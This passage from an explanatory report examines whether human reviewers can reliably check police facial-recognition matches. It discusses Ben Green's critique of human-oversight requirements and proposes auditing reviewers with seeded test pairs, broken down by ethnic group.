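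Outside auditors also depend on the police to act on their findings. OIG-NYPD (2026), the inspector general's annual report, states that the NYPD had fully implemented 159 and rejected 47 of the 275 recommendations it had responded to since 2015. In 2022 the department rejected proposals similar to the rules on edited images and annual audits that the City Council made law three years later.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight duties

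Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, objects that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, and better record-keeping would not answer that objection. For a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that such a requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for errors from the agencies and companies that chose the system to the employee who failed to catch them.

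British police practice partly supports this argument. The Home Office and police chiefs told the ICO that, until they could replace the software, they were dealing with the bias in the national database's algorithm through extra training, more oversight reports and equality assessments. None of these measures shows how many false matches reviewers catch.

Green proposes that an agency must first justify using the algorithm for the decision in question and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the human check. The public or its representatives would then review that case and decide whether the agency may go ahead. The police would have to meet this burden of proof before buying a system, so it would not fall on the people they wrongly arrest afterwards.

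The evidence on face matching is less discouraging than Green's general conclusion. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers rejected most of the strangers they saw, and staff in the New Zealand supermarkets may have stopped nearly all the wrong alerts. Operators in the early London trials, however, let many errors through. Human review of faces can work well or badly, depending on the pictures, the procedure and the reviewers.

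For a given system at a given threshold, even mediocre review is better than none, because each false match a reviewer rejects is one fewer to act on. Green would reply that the promise of review changes which system and threshold an agency chooses. Suppose a force without reviewers would accept only a strict setting that produces 10 false matches a year. If it hires reviewers who reject 80% of false matches and then loosens the setting until there are 100, it acts on 20. Twice as many innocent people come under suspicion, even though the reviewers perform as expected. The force would also get more genuine leads, and corroboration should clear some of the 20.

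Face matching is easier to test than many of the decisions that Green discusses. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts a new crime, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. But a tester can know in advance whether two photographs show the same person. A police force could therefore meet Green's demand for proof at modest cost, though it would have to repeat the test because staff change and a long run of correct matches may make reviewers less careful.

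### How to audit the reviewers

The obvious statistic is the share of matches that reviewers reject, but by itself it is almost meaningless. It depends on three things:

rejection rate = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *m*

where *q* is the share of matches that are false, *r* is the share of false matches that reviewers reject, and *m* is the share of genuine matches that they reject by mistake. Two hypothetical units show the problem. Each receives 1,000 matches.

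| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches received | 10 | 300 |
| False matches rejected | 9 | 9 |
| Genuine matches rejected | 5 | 5 |
| Overall rejection rate | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| False matches accepted | 1 | 291 |

Managers would see the same rejection rate from a unit with a very accurate system and careful reviewers as from a unit with a bad system and reviewers who approve nearly everything. The 98 approvals without a refusal in New York are similarly ambiguous, since the requests may all have been justified or nobody may have examined them properly.

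Auditors can tell the units apart by seeding their work with known false matches. If each unit received 100 false matches as difficult as its usual errors, Unit A would reject about 90 and Unit B about three. The auditors also need to seed pairs that show the same person, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. With both kinds of pair, they can calculate each reviewer's sensitivity and criterion, which distinguish a reviewer who cannot tell faces apart from one who is too inclined to answer "same".

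The seeded pairs have to resemble those that operators see in real cases. When a pair shows two different people, the force's own algorithm should score them as similar, and the probe images should be as blurred and badly lit as the usual ones. Consenting volunteers should supply the photographs. The case system must also withdraw each test before a name reaches an investigator, or the audit could lead to a wrongful arrest. For a retrospective search, the auditors would also need to seed whole candidate lists, including some without the right person, because operators spend most of their time on lists.

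Small tests give unreliable scores. A reviewer who rejects 16 of 20 false matches scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If the reviewer rejects 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. A force that runs 25,000 searches a year could mix 250 tests into its searches, which would add 1% to its workload and be enough to assess the unit as a whole and perhaps two or three individual reviewers. A force with fewer than 1,000 searches a year would have to share a test with neighbouring forces or set aside a day for testing.

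Even once these tests exist, it is still worth recording how often each reviewer rejects matches in ordinary work. If the software distributes cases at random, reviewers should receive similar shares of false matches, so one who rejects far fewer than the others deserves a closer look, though not automatic blame. If cases aren't distributed at random, a low rejection rate may only mean that the reviewer gets clearer pictures.

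Software can easily record how long a reviewer takes over each decision, but the times are easy to misread. A reviewer can rightly reject a candidate in two seconds if the man in the footage is thirty years older. A two-second acceptance is more worrying, because the reviewer cannot have compared many features. Auditors should therefore separate acceptances from rejections and compare the times with the same reviewer's results on the seeded pairs. A reviewer who takes five minutes and still accepts most pairs showing different people needs training or a different job rather than more time.

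Checks on corroboration have to start from arrests. An auditor would take every arrest that followed a match, or a random sample of them in a large force, and check whether an officer had recorded corroboration before the arrest. Evidence found afterwards does not count, however strong, because the officer did not have it when deciding. Two auditors should classify each file separately, since people can disagree about whether a probation officer's identification or a similar criminal record is independent. The audit would give the share of arrests that lacked corroboration, which The Washington Post could not calculate from the records American departments released.

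Finally, the auditors should break down the results by ethnic group. Real mistakes are too rare to compare groups, as the ten false alerts in London showed, but seeded tests can include as many faces from each group as the auditors choose. The samples still have to be large. If reviewers reject 90% of false matches in one group and 80% in another, a test with 100 false pairs from each group would detect the difference only about half the time. A test with about 200 from each would detect it 80% of the time.

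Even if reviewers reject the same share of false matches in every group, some groups can face a much higher risk of being misidentified. The National Physical Laboratory found false positive rates of 9.9% for Black women and about 0.1% for white women. If reviewers rejected 80% of the false matches in both groups, about 2% and 0.02% of searches would still end with a false match, so the gap would remain a hundredfold. To bring the rate for Black women down to 0.02%, reviewers would have to reject 99.8% of the false matches in that group, which no experiment suggests they can do. An audit therefore has to count the false matches that reach reviewers in each group as well as the share that reviewers reject. If the number reaching reviewers differs this much between groups, the force needs a different algorithm or a stricter threshold, because more careful reviewers could not close the gap.
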